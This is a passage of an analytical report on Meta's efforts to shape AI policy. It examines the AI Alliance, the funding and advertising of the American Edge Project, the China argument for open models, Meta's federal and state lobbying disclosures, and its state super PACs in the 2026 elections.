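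The AI Alliance welcomed NTIA's advice against restricting the publication of model weights. In March 2025 the Alliance asked the Trump administration to prioritize open models in government, as Meta did in the same consultation. It also wanted the government to formalize the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives academics computing power and data. That would help the Alliance's member universities much more than Meta.

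### Whose views the Alliance expresses

The AI Alliance (2025) describes itself as a community of companies, universities and nonprofits that want to spread "open innovation" in AI and make AI safer. It has been inconsistent about whom it speaks for. Its call for a veto of SB 1047 includes the words "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns", but has no list of signatories or explanation of how the members approved it. In its 2025 federal comment, it added a footnote saying that the text does not reflect the views of any particular member.

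The footnote is more plausible, because two federal agencies would be very unlikely to ask a governor to veto a state bill, and CERN, which is in Switzerland, had little reason to have an opinion on it.

Some people at the member institutions did agree with Meta. According to CalChamber (2024), faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Berkeley and other University of California campuses signed their own statement against SB 1047. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their universities. Hugging Face commented separately, in a joint letter published by Mozilla (2024) that was more favorable to the bill's goals than the Alliance was.

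These members still gave the Alliance's position more weight than Meta's name would have. In the summer of 2024, From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against SB 1047, cited the Alliance as a group of "large and small AI companies, as well as many university AI labs". The newsletter did not mention that Meta and IBM had founded the group, so a reader could easily have taken the Alliance's position for academic opposition unconnected to Meta.

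The Alliance is not a front group, because Meta's role in it is public and many members have their own reasons to want free models. But members who all want open models may still disagree about particular bills, so the Alliance's statements are poor evidence of what its member universities think about regulation.

### Who paid for the American Edge Project

The American Edge Project is a nonprofit based in Virginia and formed in December 2019. It is a 501(c)(4) organization under US tax law, so it may campaign on policy and does not have to name its donors publicly. It must file a yearly return showing how much it raised and spent.

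American Edge's first tax return, covering the period to October 2020, showed a single donation of $4 million. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had told the Washington Post in May 2020 that it was contributing to the group. *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*, a 2022 report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, concluded from these two facts that Facebook was the only donor. A person who worked with American Edge later confirmed this to CNBC and said that Facebook had also given $34 million the following year. The only other contribution that year was $25,000, so Meta provided $38 million, or more than 99.9% of the group's income, in its first two financial years.

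Grantable's *American Edge*, a database page compiled from the tax returns, shows what happened next:

| Financial year ending in October | Income | Spending | Share known to come from Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | All |
| 2021 | $34.0 million | $21.6 million | All but $25,000 |
| 2022 | $47.5 million | $46.8 million | Donors not public |
| 2023 | $31.9 million | $30.4 million | Donors not public |
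| 2024 | $24.1 million | $34.0 million | Donors not public |
| 2025 | $26.1 million | $28.2 million | Donors not public |

Excluding investment income, American Edge raised exactly $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. Such round sums suggest one donor or very few, but do not identify them. In May 2025, Axios (2025), citing the Washington Post, still described the group as backed by millions from Meta. Meta probably gave most of the later money too, since no other large donor is known. But public evidence shows the source of only $38 million of the $167.6 million that the group raised over the six years.

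The American Edge Project's leaders come from both parties. Doug Kelly has been chief executive since 2021. The president is Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission who opposes most campaign finance rules (Microsoft's president has the same name). The other directors are Chris Carney, a former Democratic congressman, and Susana Martinez, a former Republican governor of New Mexico. In its 2021 financial year, it also paid $1.1 million to Cavalry, founded by former strategists for the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell, and $910,000 to Global Strategy Group, founded by three Democratic strategists.

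Cause IQ's database page *American Edge* lists only one employee in 2023. Most of the money pays for publicity. In the 2021 financial year, just over $19 million of the $21.6 million went on "media placement and strategic services".

The group also gives small grants to organizations in its coalition. In 2020 it paid eight of them between $7,500 and $25,000 each. The Tech Transparency Project found that at least 12 of the 24 members received money from either American Edge or Facebook. Several wrote opinion articles or promoted the group's advertisements. A small business association or a free-market think tank might well have opposed regulation anyway, so the grants do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, but they helped American Edge present one company's campaign as the view of many organizations. The coalition included NetChoice, which later asked the governor of Illinois to veto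 SB 315.

### How its subject moved from antitrust to AI

American Edge's first advertisement, in August 2020, showed people using technology during the pandemic and ended with the words "Technology is keeping America connected." It did not mention any policy.

American Edge's tone changed in June 2021, when a House committee approved a package of antitrust bills that would have made it harder for companies like Facebook to buy competitors. The group published a list of five ways in which the package would let China win. In August it ran a television advertisement that showed the Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean flags and warned that "overreaching bills" would strengthen America's adversaries. According to figures that CNBC obtained from AdImpact, the group spent more than $5 million on television and digital advertising in 2021 and more than $10 million on television in 2022. Nearly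 all of the bills failed to get a vote of the full House or Senate.

The group also paid the polling company Ipsos for five surveys between October 2020 and September 2021. In one, 81% of voters thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology. American Edge's headline for the last survey was that voters wanted lawmakers to focus on security and jobs instead of breaking up technology companies. But in a 2021 poll by Vox and Data for Progress, 59% supported breaking them up. People can hold both opinions, so the 81% result is not evidence against antitrust law.

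By early 2024 American Edge had turned to AI. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 of its advertisements between February and June, seen by between 6 million and 7.5 million people. The advertisements warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States, and one called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Many asked readers to write to their representatives, but none named a bill, so they cannot be tied to SB 1047 in particular. American Edge paid Meta between $150,000 and $190,000 to run them on Facebook, less than 0.6% of what it spent that year.

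American Edge ran a larger campaign in May 2025, spending a seven-figure sum on a television advertisement that said the country that dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence will define the future". The advertisement ended with "We must protect our competitive edge", the same line that had ended the group's antitrust advertisement in August 2021. American Edge had used the same warning about China against two different kinds of law, both of which threatened Meta. This suggests that it chose the argument before it looked at the AI bills, though the warning may still be right about AI.

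Independent polls also show that Americans do not draw American Edge's conclusion. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found that most care about staying ahead. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that when a Fox News poll made voters choose, 8 in 10 wanted careful development and 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. An earlier poll covered by Time found that 63% would make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. Publishing a model's weights makes it available in every country, so such a law would probably rule out the most powerful open releases.

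American Edge listed Facebook as a coalition member on its website but did not say that Facebook had provided nearly all of its funding. In December 2024 it published a policy brief that compared Meta's Llama 3.1 and two other American models favorably with Chinese ones. The brief's methods section does not mention Meta's funding. Fox News, which got the brief first, did not mention it either and called American Edge a "pro-tech advocacy group".

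When CNBC asked about the $34 million, Meta declined to comment and referred the reporters to American Edge. Kelly replied that threats to America's technological edge affected its security and economy. He gave Transformer a similar answer about China in 2024, and Meta did not respond. Kelly did not discuss who funded the group in either statement. The Tech Transparency Project has political donors, including foundations backed by George Soros and the founders of Craigslist and eBay, but its main claim about American Edge rests on a publicly available tax return.

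### The premises of the China argument

The December 2024 brief, American Edge Project's *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models* (2024), contains the fullest version of the argument. Its reasoning is roughly this:

1. The country whose models the world builds on will gain economic power, and its values will spread with its technology.
2. Chinese developers give away strong models, which other countries adopt because they are cheap.
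3. The United States can compete only if it offers strong open models as well as closed ones.
4. Heavy regulation or export limits would weaken American models and leave Chinese ones untouched.
5. Such measures would therefore hand leadership to China.

Meta made the same case to the White House in March 2025, when it called open models essential to winning the race with China. The AI Alliance's version is milder. In its statement on SB 1047, the Alliance warned that the bill would damage California's competitiveness but did not name China.

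### How close the Chinese models are

The American lead over Chinese models is probably a matter of months, close enough for the competition to be real. The US government's testing center, CAISI, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4, then the leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American systems. Less than three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. *China’s ‘open source’ AI isn’t a gift — it’s a Trojan horse*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that the benchmarking firm Arena ranked K3 first in six of seven main categories, ahead of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Arena's rankings are based on users' votes for the better of two answers, so they measure what people like more than what a model can do on long or difficult work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought K3 looked almost as good as the best American models. American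 companies have since released stronger closed models, including Meta's Muse Wonder in October.

AEI, a conservative think tank, cites a Stanford finding that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%, down from double digits. This shows the same trend, but a percentage lead in test scores can't be converted into months.

China leads in open-weight models. Chan describes the field as overwhelmingly Chinese, and in October 2026 Lambert placed even Muse Spark Open behind the best Chinese models. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI finds that developers around the world are adopting Chinese models. Americans are willing to use them too, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

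Chinese AI developers have advanced through their own research as well as by copying. Brookings notes that American researchers recognize real innovations in the developers' published work, and that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model. American policy on open weights is therefore only one influence on how fast China advances, and perhaps a small one.

### Whether regulation would cause the loss

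The argument's fourth premise is its weakest. China took the lead in open models while American developers were free to publish whatever they wanted. No state law on frontier models took effect until January 2026. Meta fell behind because Llama 4 disappointed, and in April 2026 it chose to release its new model as a closed one. A defender could say that the threat of regulation discouraged American companies, but Meta gave security and performance as the reasons for its decisions.

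American Edge reports that in late 2024 Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 cost $0.20 per million tokens and GPT-4 cost $4.40. Regulation cannot explain that 22-fold difference, because American frontier developers had almost no AI safety laws to comply with at the time. The brief also cites research in which 16% of companies would switch to Chinese technology if regulation made American products more expensive. That would be a real loss, but most companies would not switch.

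The brief also contrasts American and European regulation with China's rush to deploy AI, yet it describes China as a strict regulator. It quotes a 2023 report that Chinese companies would have to pass a government security review before offering a chatbot, and it says Chinese law requires developers to prevent content the authorities consider harmful. These rules mainly concern political speech in services offered inside China, so they may not slow the export of model weights much. Still, Chinese developers caught up under a form of pre-release review, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such rules make a country fall behind.

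A US government order of June 12, 2026 is better evidence for the argument. It required Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to switch both off worldwide. Days later the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.AI, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was nearly as capable. Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Foreign companies learned that Washington could cut off their access to an American model overnight, while a Chinese model they had downloaded would keep working.

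Even so, Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, and a rise in share prices does not show that use rose. The order also concerned closed models and was far harsher than anything in the state laws. A developer can publish a safety framework, report incidents and pay an auditor without cutting off anyone's access to its model. The China argument is therefore fairly strong against sudden bans and unilateral export limits, but weak against the transparency laws that Meta and its allies have mostly faced since 2025.

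### Whether Chinese values come with the weights

American Edge calls Chinese open models a "Trojan horse" for the Communist Party's values. It asked three Chinese and three American models the same questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs. The American models answered in detail. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large responded that "no one was killed" in Tiananmen Square, while Qwen2 and ChatGLM-4 sometimes began an answer and then erased it.

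The censorship is real, but the test shows less about open weights than American Edge suggests, because its testers used the models through websites. When an answer disappears halfway or turns into an error message, a separate filter on the host's machines seems to be responsible, and someone who downloads the weights does not have to run that filter. A false answer from the model itself is a more serious problem, since the weights will produce it wherever they are run.

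Users can also retrain the model. The brief mentions that Abacus AI, a San Francisco startup, fine-tuned an Alibaba model and named it "Liberated Qwen". American Edge presents this as a sign of Chinese influence over American developers, but the example also shows that fine-tuning can change what a Chinese model will discuss. The concern is more reasonable for the many users who will never alter a model, and for slight biases that nobody notices.

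*Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives a better reason to worry. Open models take less computing power to run, so Chinese factories can deploy them widely even without the best chips. The factories then collect industrial data that nobody else has, which Chinese companies can use to improve their systems. But this would work with any good open model, so if Meta published a stronger one than Moonshot's, Chinese factories could use that too.

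### Llama and the Chinese military

Advocates of American open models therefore have to address what China gains from them. In the best-known example, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to build ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institution.

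Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States. Kelly had used a similar figure, $1.4 trillion, in his statement to Transformer. The American Edge brief takes the $1.4 trillion figure from a May 2020 Bloomberg article about Chinese technology in general, so it does not measure AI spending.

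The first part of Meta's reply shows the limits of a licence, because Meta could not detect or stop the researchers. The second part was reasonable in 2024, because the researchers trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, very little for a language model, and could have started from a Chinese model instead. It is even more reasonable now that the best Chinese open models are stronger than Meta's.

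But that defence would fail if American open models became the best in the world, as Zuckerberg wants. American Edge answers that China has already gained access to America's most advanced models and may have stolen some, so restrictions would achieve little. Theft does weaken the case for secrecy, but it is slower and less certain than a free download, and developers can make it harder with better security.

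Some independent analysts accept the trade-off. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends stronger American support for open models to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its own. It also recommends that the government adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences. Muse Glimmer already has such a licence, but the much larger Muse Spark Open does not.

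## What lobbying filings show about Meta's spending on AI

Meta does not have to publish what it gives the American Edge Project, but it has to report what it spends on lobbying the federal government. It reported spending about $26.3 million in 2025. The reports cover subjects from children's safety to undersea cables, with no separate figure for AI, so any estimate of Meta's spending on AI lobbying depends heavily on how the total is divided.

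### What companies must disclose

A company with its own lobbyists has to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. According to *Compliance Webinar* (Gross, 2026), the duty begins when at least one employee makes two or more lobbying contacts and spends at least 20% of their time on lobbying. The company then has 45 days to register. An outside lobbying firm has to register separately for each client, according to a form from the Clerk of the House of Representatives.

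Companies and firms then file an LD-2 report every quarter. They choose issue codes, such as TAX for taxation or CPI for the computer industry. Under each code, they list the subjects and bills they lobbied on, the lobbyists who did the work, and the parts of government they contacted. They give a single total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and do not have to divide it among the codes or say whether they supported a bill. Companies can also choose among three accounting methods, two of which use definitions from tax law that may include some state lobbying, so two companies' totals may not cover exactly the same activities.

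The federal totals generally leave out advertising to the public, grants to advocacy groups, lobbying in the states and spending on elections. Meta (2026) lists organizations it worked with in 2025, without giving amounts. The list includes the AI Alliance, the American Edge Project, NetChoice, TechNet and the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that welcomed the White House's preemption proposal.

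The reports also show little of what Zuckerberg does himself. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying does not have to register, so Zuckerberg's August 2026 phone call with Trump and his draft of the White House accord probably do not appear in them. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, adds that he sits on a White House advisory council on AI. Meta must have spent almost nothing on the accord, which is the best-documented case of its influence on AI policy.

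### Meta's federal totals

| Period | Meta's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About $19.2 million |
| 2023 | About $19.3 million |
| 2024 | About $24.4 million |
| 2025 | About $26.3 million |
| January–March 2026 | $7.08 million |
| April–June 2026 | Nearly $6 million |
| July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives the latest figure and reports that it was the highest of any Big Tech company that quarter. Meta does not have to report on the last quarter of 2026 until January.

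Meta's yearly lobbying spending rose by more than a third between 2022 and 2025, with most of the increase in 2024. SB 1047 was debated that year, but it was a state bill, and Congress was also considering a major children's safety law. In the first nine months of 2026, Meta spent about $19 million, about 4% less than in the same period of 2025, even though the federal government was now deciding on preemption, pre-release review and a possible AI regulator.

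### Estimating the AI share of one report

Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026, whose text Quiver Quantitative reproduces, shows how hard it is to isolate the money spent on AI. It lists 39 bills by number, counting the House and Senate versions of a bill once. Nine are mainly about AI:

- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers.
- The RISE Act would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work.
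- The SANDBOX Act would let companies testing AI products apply for waivers from federal rules.
- The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority for advanced chips.
- The SAFE BOTs Act and the AWARE Act deal with children's use of chatbots.
- The NO FAKES Act deals with AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses.
- The AI Fraud Accountability Act and the AI for Main Street Act concern fraud and small businesses.

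The report also has two general entries, "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" and issues related to AI wearables, such as Meta's smart glasses. Open models, model weights and the preemption of state AI laws do not appear in any entry. Meta may have discussed all three under "continued conversations", but the report doesn't show whether it did.

The only strict lower bound on the AI spending is a little above zero, because Meta reported some AI lobbying but not what it cost. The upper bound is the whole $7.08 million. Meta certainly spent some of that on other subjects, but the report does not show how much. An estimate between the two has to assume how the money was divided:

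| Assumption | Calculation | AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Every named bill cost the same | 9/39 × $7.08 million | About $1.63 million |
| Same, counting only the whistleblower, RISE and SANDBOX bills, which most directly affect developers' duties | 3/39 × $7.08 million | About $540,000 |
| Every issue code cost the same, and so did every bill within a code | 1/10 × 9/36 × $7.08 million | About $180,000 |

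The last row divides the total evenly among the ten subject headings that Meta's entries seem to fall under. The computer-industry heading covers 36 of the 39 bills, including all nine AI bills. The lobbying-records site congress.wiki also divides each report's total evenly among its issues. Assuming an even split is no less reasonable than the assumption in the first row, but it gives a figure one-ninth as large.

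Neither assumption is likely to be right, because some bills take far more work than others. About half of the 39 bills concern children's safety online. House members had introduced many of these together, so one meeting could have covered a dozen of them. Issue One also reports that Meta tried to add legal immunity for the industry to the Kids Online Safety Act, which could have taken more effort than all the AI bills combined. On the other hand, the "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" could represent months of work, and a count of bills would leave them out. The subjects also overlap. The SAFE BOTs Act concerns both AI and child safety, and a privacy bill may restrict the data Meta can use for training.

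The problem is clearest in Meta's Senate filing for the first quarter of 2025, *Lobbying Report* (2025), which lists only three bills, none of them mainly about AI. The method in the first row would put Meta's AI lobbying that quarter at zero, although the filing has the same entry about continued conversations on AI.

The reports are more useful for finding out what Meta lobbied on. Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter of 2025 lists H.R. 1, the budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This fits the Financial Times report that Meta lobbied for the moratorium but does not confirm it, because the bill also contained large tax cuts for companies. Meta listed the bill under the computer-industry code rather than taxation, but it listed every other bill in that report under the same code.

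### Outside firms and double counting

Meta also hires outside firms, which file their own reports. In a U.S. Senate (2026) filing, the law firm Venable reported $40,000 from Meta for work on issues related to social networking in the second quarter of 2026. William McGinley's firm lobbied for Meta on trade, according to another U.S. Senate filing. McGinley had been the top lawyer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Meta paid him $120,000 for the second half of 2025, and he reported speaking with the White House on its behalf, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026).

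congress.wiki lists $320,000 over four reports from AVOQ and about $200,000 over four reports from Off Hill Strategies, two firms that lobbied for Meta partly on AI. Both also covered other subjects, so their totals don't set a minimum for Meta's spending on AI lobbying. The total for a firm that lobbied for Meta only on AI would set a firmer minimum than Meta's own report does.

An employer's total should already include what it pays outside lobbying firms, so adding those firms' reports to Meta's counts the same money twice. contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc* puts Meta's federal lobbying in 2025 at $3.4 million, which is far too low for the company's total and probably covers only the outside firms. Adding it to the $26.3 million would overstate Meta's spending by about 13%. The outside firms' reports are still useful for the names of lobbyists and the subjects they worked on. Issue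 One counted 86 lobbyists working for Meta in the spring of 2026, but Meta's own report a year earlier listed 13, so most of the 86 probably worked for outside firms.

Amended reports can cause the same mistake. Quiver Quantitative published two totals for Meta's second quarter of 2025, $5.77 million and $5.96 million, probably because Meta amended its report. The higher figure fits the yearly total. An accurate sum includes only the latest version of each of Meta's own reports.

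### California, other states and the European Union

California's quarterly lobbying reports separate payments to a company's own lobbyists, fees to lobbying firms, and other payments to influence the state, which can include advertisements urging people to contact legislators. A California total can therefore include activities that a federal total leaves out. If the $219,800 reported for the first half of 2025 counts only payments to Meta's own lobbyists, comparing it with the full-year total of nearly $5 million overstates how sharply Meta's spending rose in the second half.

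Other states have separate filing systems. Ohio JLEC's *View Employer Legislative AER* (2026), a filing with the state's legislative ethics office, lists 14 agents for Meta in the last four months of 2025. Their subjects included a bill on deepfakes and another on parental controls in app stores. Nobody appears to have published a reliable total of Meta's lobbying across all states.

In the European Union, organizations enter a yearly estimate of their lobbying costs in a public transparency register. In autumn 2025, Meta's entry listed about €10 million, or roughly $11 million. The estimates cover meetings with officials as well as policy papers, events and publicity campaigns meant to influence the EU institutions. Companies make the estimates themselves, often as a range, and do not divide them by subject, so the entry cannot show how much Meta spent on the AI Act.

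The federal, Californian and European figures add up to about $42 million, less than 0.03% of Meta's revenue in 2024. This sum is only a rough guide to scale because the figures cover different periods and activities. Meta could afford to spend far more on lobbying if it thought the money would help.

### Meta compared with other AI companies

| Company | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
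| Meta | About $13.1 million | Down about 6% from the first half of 2025 |
| Google (Alphabet) | $9.4 million or about $6.5 million, depending on the count | Little change by the lower count |
| Anthropic | About $3.5 million | Nearly tripled |
| Nvidia | About $2.6 million | Little change between the two quarters |
| OpenAI | About $2.2 million | Nearly doubled |

The growth figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the lower figure for Google, come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. The higher figure for Google is the sum of Issue One's two quarterly figures for Alphabet, the first of which Tech Oversight reproduces. The two figures may cover different parts of the company, since Google lobbies through several legal entities.

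Meta still spends several times as much as any of the newer AI companies, but the gap is narrowing. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. Together they spent nearly $6 million in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as Meta alone, according to 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026).

Nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying concerns AI in some way, unlike Meta's. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent about as much on AI as Anthropic if its AI lobbying cost $1.63 million, as the count of bills suggests, but far less than either company if it cost $180,000. Meta is the largest lobbying spender of the five, but its reports do not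 show that it spends the most on AI.

### Published totals for "AI lobbying"

The most widely quoted total is in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. It counts a firm's whole fee from a client if the firm's lobbying report for that client contains any of a list of keywords, which include "big data" and "smart glasses" as well as "artificial intelligence". This overstates the amount whenever the firm also lobbied on other subjects. But the total leaves out the reports that companies file for themselves, where most of Meta's spending appears. The $130 million could therefore be higher or lower than the true total. Bloomberg Government explains these limits in a note on its method, but its later *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026)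 called the figure simply "AI lobbying".

The $130 million total also combines spending by opposing sides, so it does not measure how much the industry spent against regulation. It includes the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies and paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, and Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and SB 315.

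Issue One's figures come from the companies' own reports but cover lobbying on every subject. It found that 11 companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than the same group spent a year earlier. The subheading of its analysis wrongly gives the period as April to June. Minkin (2025) reported Issue One's earlier count of $50 million for the first nine months of 2025, but that count covered only seven companies, so the two totals cannot show a trend. Adding the trade associations' spending to their members' may also count some membership fees twice.

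OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying records, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023, which is good evidence that interest in AI was spreading. These organizations spent more than $957 million on federal lobbying across all subjects that year. That total is much less informative because it includes all the federal lobbying spending of any organization that mentioned AI even once.

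*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. This implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter total $4.4 million. POGO probably added the fees of outside lobbying firms to company totals that already included them.

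## Meta's super PACs in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Meta set up the first of four super PACs to elect state politicians who favor the technology industry. It committed $65 million to them, about two and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying that year. A year later it took back $25 million.

### How company money reaches a state race

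Federal law bars corporations from giving money to candidates for Congress, so Meta runs a separate committee, Meta PAC, for employees who want to support federal candidates. Meta PAC gave $663,200 to current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi. That is about 1% of what Meta committed to its super PACs.

Meta can spend far more through super PACs, which buy their own advertising, than through direct contributions to candidates. In California, for example, an individual can give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*). A company can pay for millions of dollars of advertising for the same candidate through an outside group.

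Meta's four super PACs are "527 organizations", named after the section of the tax code that exempts political groups from tax. Such groups report their donors and spending to the Internal Revenue Service, or in some cases only to a state. Their state spending therefore does not appear in Federal Election Commission records, which many counts of AI money in elections rely on.

Meta writes that it supports candidates whose positions fit its "public policy views and business interests", and that it never contributes expecting something in return. Both statements can be true if the second refers only to bargains with individual candidates, since a company can benefit from a friendlier legislature without such a bargain.

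### Why Meta chose the states

Meta could legally have funded super PACs in federal races too, as other technology investors did, but it concentrated on the states because they were passing the laws it disliked. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* points out that Congress rarely passes technology bills, which had suited technology companies well, but that states often pass them much more easily. Meta counted more than 1,100 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Meta lists among the groups it works with, told CIO Dive that companies don't start super PACs for issues that don't matter.

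California was the most important state for Meta's super PACs. Route Fifty (2026) reported that its legislature had considered more than 50 bills regulating AI since December 2024. Its Democratic supermajority made such bills more likely to pass there than in most states.

State races are also cheap. Meta's committee in Illinois set out to influence four legislative primaries with about $750,000. Another AI group spent almost the same amount on one congressional candidate in Texas.

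### The four committees and their money

Meta announced the California committee in August 2025. Its name is Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and the first four initials spell "META". The larger American Technology Excellence Project followed in September, to support candidates of both parties across the country. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, run it. Meta gave it three aims:

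- promoting and defending American technology companies and leadership
- advocating for AI progress
- putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI

None of these mentions open models or frontier safety laws. The third is closer to Meta's dispute over children's safety, in which it wants app stores, not apps like Instagram, to verify ages and get parents' approval. So the $65 million campaign was not purely about AI, although newspapers usually describe it that way.

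The two smaller committees, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, each support one party. ProPublica's database pages on them, compiled from IRS filings, show that both began reporting in November 2025 and raised no money until 2026.

| Committee | Candidates it supports | Money |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | State candidates of both parties | $45 million received, $22 million returned |
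| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California state candidates | $20 million received, $3 million returned |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans, at first in Texas | $2.75 million received by March 2026 |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats, at first in Illinois | $2.75 million received by March 2026 |

Adding up the last column would probably count some money twice. The $65 million is the sum of the first two rows. ProPublica lists about $6 million that the American Technology Excellence Project passed on to other political groups, roughly what the two smaller committees received together. The project seems to have been their main source of funds, although one Texas report describes money that Forge the Future received in February as coming from Meta itself.

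Citing the New York Times, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that the American Technology Excellence Project returned its $22 million in two payments in July and August 2026. This left Meta's commitment at $40 million, with $23 million in the national committee and $17 million in the Californian one.

### The races

| Race | Candidate and party | Spending by Meta's committee | Main issues for Meta |
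|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois House, 12th District | Paul Kendrick, Democrat | At least $142,000 | Social media tax, data-center incentives, algorithms for minors |
| Illinois House, 13th, 34th and 40th Districts | Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade, Democrats | Most of the rest of about $750,000 | Same |
| Texas comptroller | Kelly Hancock, Republican | About $495,000 | AI and data centers |
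| Texas Senate | Trent Ashby, Republican | About $194,000 | Same |
| Texas Senate | David Cook, Republican | About $174,000 | Same |
| Texas Senate | Brett Ligon, Republican | About $152,000 | Same |
| Texas House | Eight Republican incumbents | About $215,000 in total | Same |
| California governor | Xavier Becerra, Democrat | About $1.2 million | AI and data-center bills |

Of the candidates Meta backed in the Illinois primaries on March 17, only Kendrick won, which IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called "a dismal showing". Andrade, an incumbent, lost. The winner was Miguel Alvelo Rivera, according to the *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) from United Working Families, a left-wing group in Chicago. The committee reported total spending of $694,332 by the end of March, so the $750,000 may be Meta's initial contribution to the committee rather than the amount it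 spent on the four races.

The Illinois races had little to do with frontier models. The news item *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* lists the bills at stake as a social media tax, a two-year moratorium on data center incentives, and limits on algorithms for minors. The results also could not have affected SB 315, because it became law in July and the winners do not take office until January 2027.

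In Texas, Forge the Future spent on Republican primaries. It spent the most to support Hancock for comptroller, according to Waltens, who compiled the Texas amounts from campaign filings. The comptroller is the state's chief tax official and certifies data centers for a sales-tax exemption, which may be why Meta spent 40% of its Texas money on that race. It spent much less on each of the eight House incumbents, from just under $9,000 to nearly $38,000. No particular Texas bill was pending, and the legislature does not meet until 2027, when its leaders plan to take up data centers. Meta owns several data centers in Texas, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that officials disagree over how to regulate such facilities while the state is short of water.

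Waltens wrote before the vote, so his figures show where the money went but not whether the candidates won. According to those figures, the committee spent nearly all of the money through one consulting firm, FP1 Strategies, on digital advertising, mail and phone calls to primary voters. The filings do not record what the advertisements were about. In Texas, the committee used the name "Forge the Future Project with Meta", so voters could see who was paying.

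The California race mattered to Meta because the governor can veto bills, as Newsom did with SB 1047. Becerra was the Democratic nominee in a heavily Democratic state, so he would have been the favorite in November even without Meta's help. Meta and Google were also among the large donors to outside groups in the state's legislative races. Johnson and Kimelman calculate that technology interests provided at least 20% of the contributions to those groups. Outside spending on the races had passed $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022.

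KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* reports that most of the candidates the technology industry favored in the spring fell short, though some won. That result also covers venture capitalists, AI executives and billionaires who gave separately, so it does not show how the candidates backed by Meta's committee did.

Meta's committees spent about $3.1 million on the races in the table, less than a tenth of the $40 million that remained after the refunds. They also supported primary candidates in other states, particularly those considering AI laws or moratoriums on data centers, so the record of one win in four covers only Illinois.

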